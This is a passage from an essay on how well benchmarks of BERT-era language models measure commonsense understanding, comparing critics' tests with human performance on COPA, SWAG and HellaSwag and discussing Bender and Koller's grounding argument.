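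Bean and colleagues found similar gaps in 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are weak evidence about the tests from BERT's time, because the initial search found only 14 papers from 2018 and 2019.

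They also note that a commonsense score can reflect both reasoning and prior knowledge. They recommend testing the required knowledge separately, so that researchers don't mistake a missing fact for an inability to reason. For the toy-car question in CommonsenseQA, this would mean checking whether BERT has learned where children keep their toys before asking it to choose the most specific place.

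### Would people pass the same tests?

People also rely on shortcuts. Piantadosi and Hill point out that people's beliefs about a subject influence their formal reasoning, and that larger language models reproduce this tendency more closely. An error caused by a familiar association is therefore not enough to show that a person or model lacks understanding.

People pass at least one of the tests that BERT's critics proposed. Crowd workers had little trouble with the mirrored COPA questions, so they could change their answer when the situation changed. There is less evidence that people pass others, such as the SWAG tests with missing or shuffled text, for which Zellers and colleagues give no human scores.

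HellaSwag removed wrong endings that fooled people but kept those that fooled BERT. A test that kept only the questions people missed could make human common sense look terrible. It would be a poor test, because if most people prefer another ending, the official answer is probably wrong. But this means that human judgment determines the correct answers on a test that people also take.

Critics can also treat very high scores as evidence against understanding. Bender and Koller argue that when a system exceeds the level of agreement among human annotators on a crowdsourced task, the task probably contains statistical artifacts. This is a sensible warning about the task, but if critics also treat every score below the human level as a lack of understanding, almost no score could be evidence that a model understands.

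Requiring direct contact with the world would also count against people, most of whom can use "force" and "mass" sensibly without knowing what the words ultimately refer to in physics. A defender of Bender and Koller could answer that people have learned many other words through seeing, touching and talking with others, and can build on those. BERT had no such experience, but *Symbols and grounding in large language models* separates the question of how a model learned from whether, once trained, it can represent what an adult understands.
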